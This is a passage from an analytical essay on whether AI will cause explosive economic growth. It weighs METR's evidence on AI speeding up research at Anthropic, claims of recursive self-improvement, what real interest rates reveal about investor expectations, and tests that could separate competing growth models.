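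This is better evidence than staff surveys. In informal polls, some employees said the newest model made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR gave those answers very little weight. It relied more on test scores, including those of unreleased models. But these scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the cuts make them harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

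Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* infers that AI may be able to improve itself without people in less than a year. METR's estimate doesn't imply this. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can also speed up research by using far more computing power to run AI assistants. The pace of progress would then double because of AI but still fall once the company stopped adding computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise shows, in a formal model, that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop. Such a loop can also begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

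### What interest rates reveal

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that doesn't depend on data from AI companies. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expected explosive growth, real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation, should therefore rise today. A standard formula is

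real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth of consumption

where ρ measures impatience and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by one point. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, because saving for a future that never comes is pointless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low rates on long-term bonds that investors didn't expect either outcome within about thirty years.

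Real interest rates would be noticeably high if investors were certain of explosive growth, but the test is weak at detecting a belief that it is only modestly probable. Suppose that consumption will grow by 2% a year for twenty years and then possibly by 30% a year for ten. With θ at 1, certainty that the explosive decade would happen would raise the real rate on a thirty-year bond by about 8 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2 points, and a 10% chance by only 0.3. The bond's price depends mostly on the futures without explosive growth, because its fixed payment would matter little to people who had become enormously rich.

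A change of 0.3 points could have many other causes. Real rates on long-term American bonds rose by more than two percentage points between the end of 2021 and late 2023, as the Federal Reserve fought inflation. Government deficits and borrowing to build data centres can also push rates up. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down even if they expected the economy to boom.

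Investors can also be wrong, and those who disagree with the market may not have enough money to move it. Interest rates therefore reflect what investors believe about growth and don't show whether a growth model is correct. Low rates are still some evidence against the claim that explosive growth within twenty years is nearly certain, but they are compatible with Davidson's estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century.

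### What would separate the models

Machines don't yet do nearly all work, so today's slow growth isn't evidence for or against the claim that growth would explode if they did.

This defence has a limit, because most people who make the claim also expect the automation to happen by some date. Slow growth in 2040, for example, would count heavily against Bayesian Investor's forecast of capable robots followed by explosive growth. It would count against the growth model itself only if the robots had arrived on time, since otherwise only the prediction about robots would have failed.

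More revealing evidence could come from industries in which AI takes over most tasks but not all of them. If machine work can easily substitute for scarce human work, such an industry should produce far more, and machines should receive a growing share of its income even as AI gets cheaper. If the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, output should rise modestly while wages and spending shift to those tasks. So far, coding looks more like the second case. But evidence from one industry isn't conclusive, because workers and customers can move to others.

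Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish to help test the feedback loop in AI research, such as how fast algorithms are improving, how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistants, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both. If doubling the staff alone hardly helped, a shortage of computers would soon limit what millions of AI researchers could achieve.

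A slowdown in the supply of chips would be another good test. If AI progress kept speeding up while companies had roughly the same computers and number of researchers, that would be direct evidence of a self-sustaining loop. If progress slowed along with the supply of chips, the recent acceleration probably depended on adding more chips.
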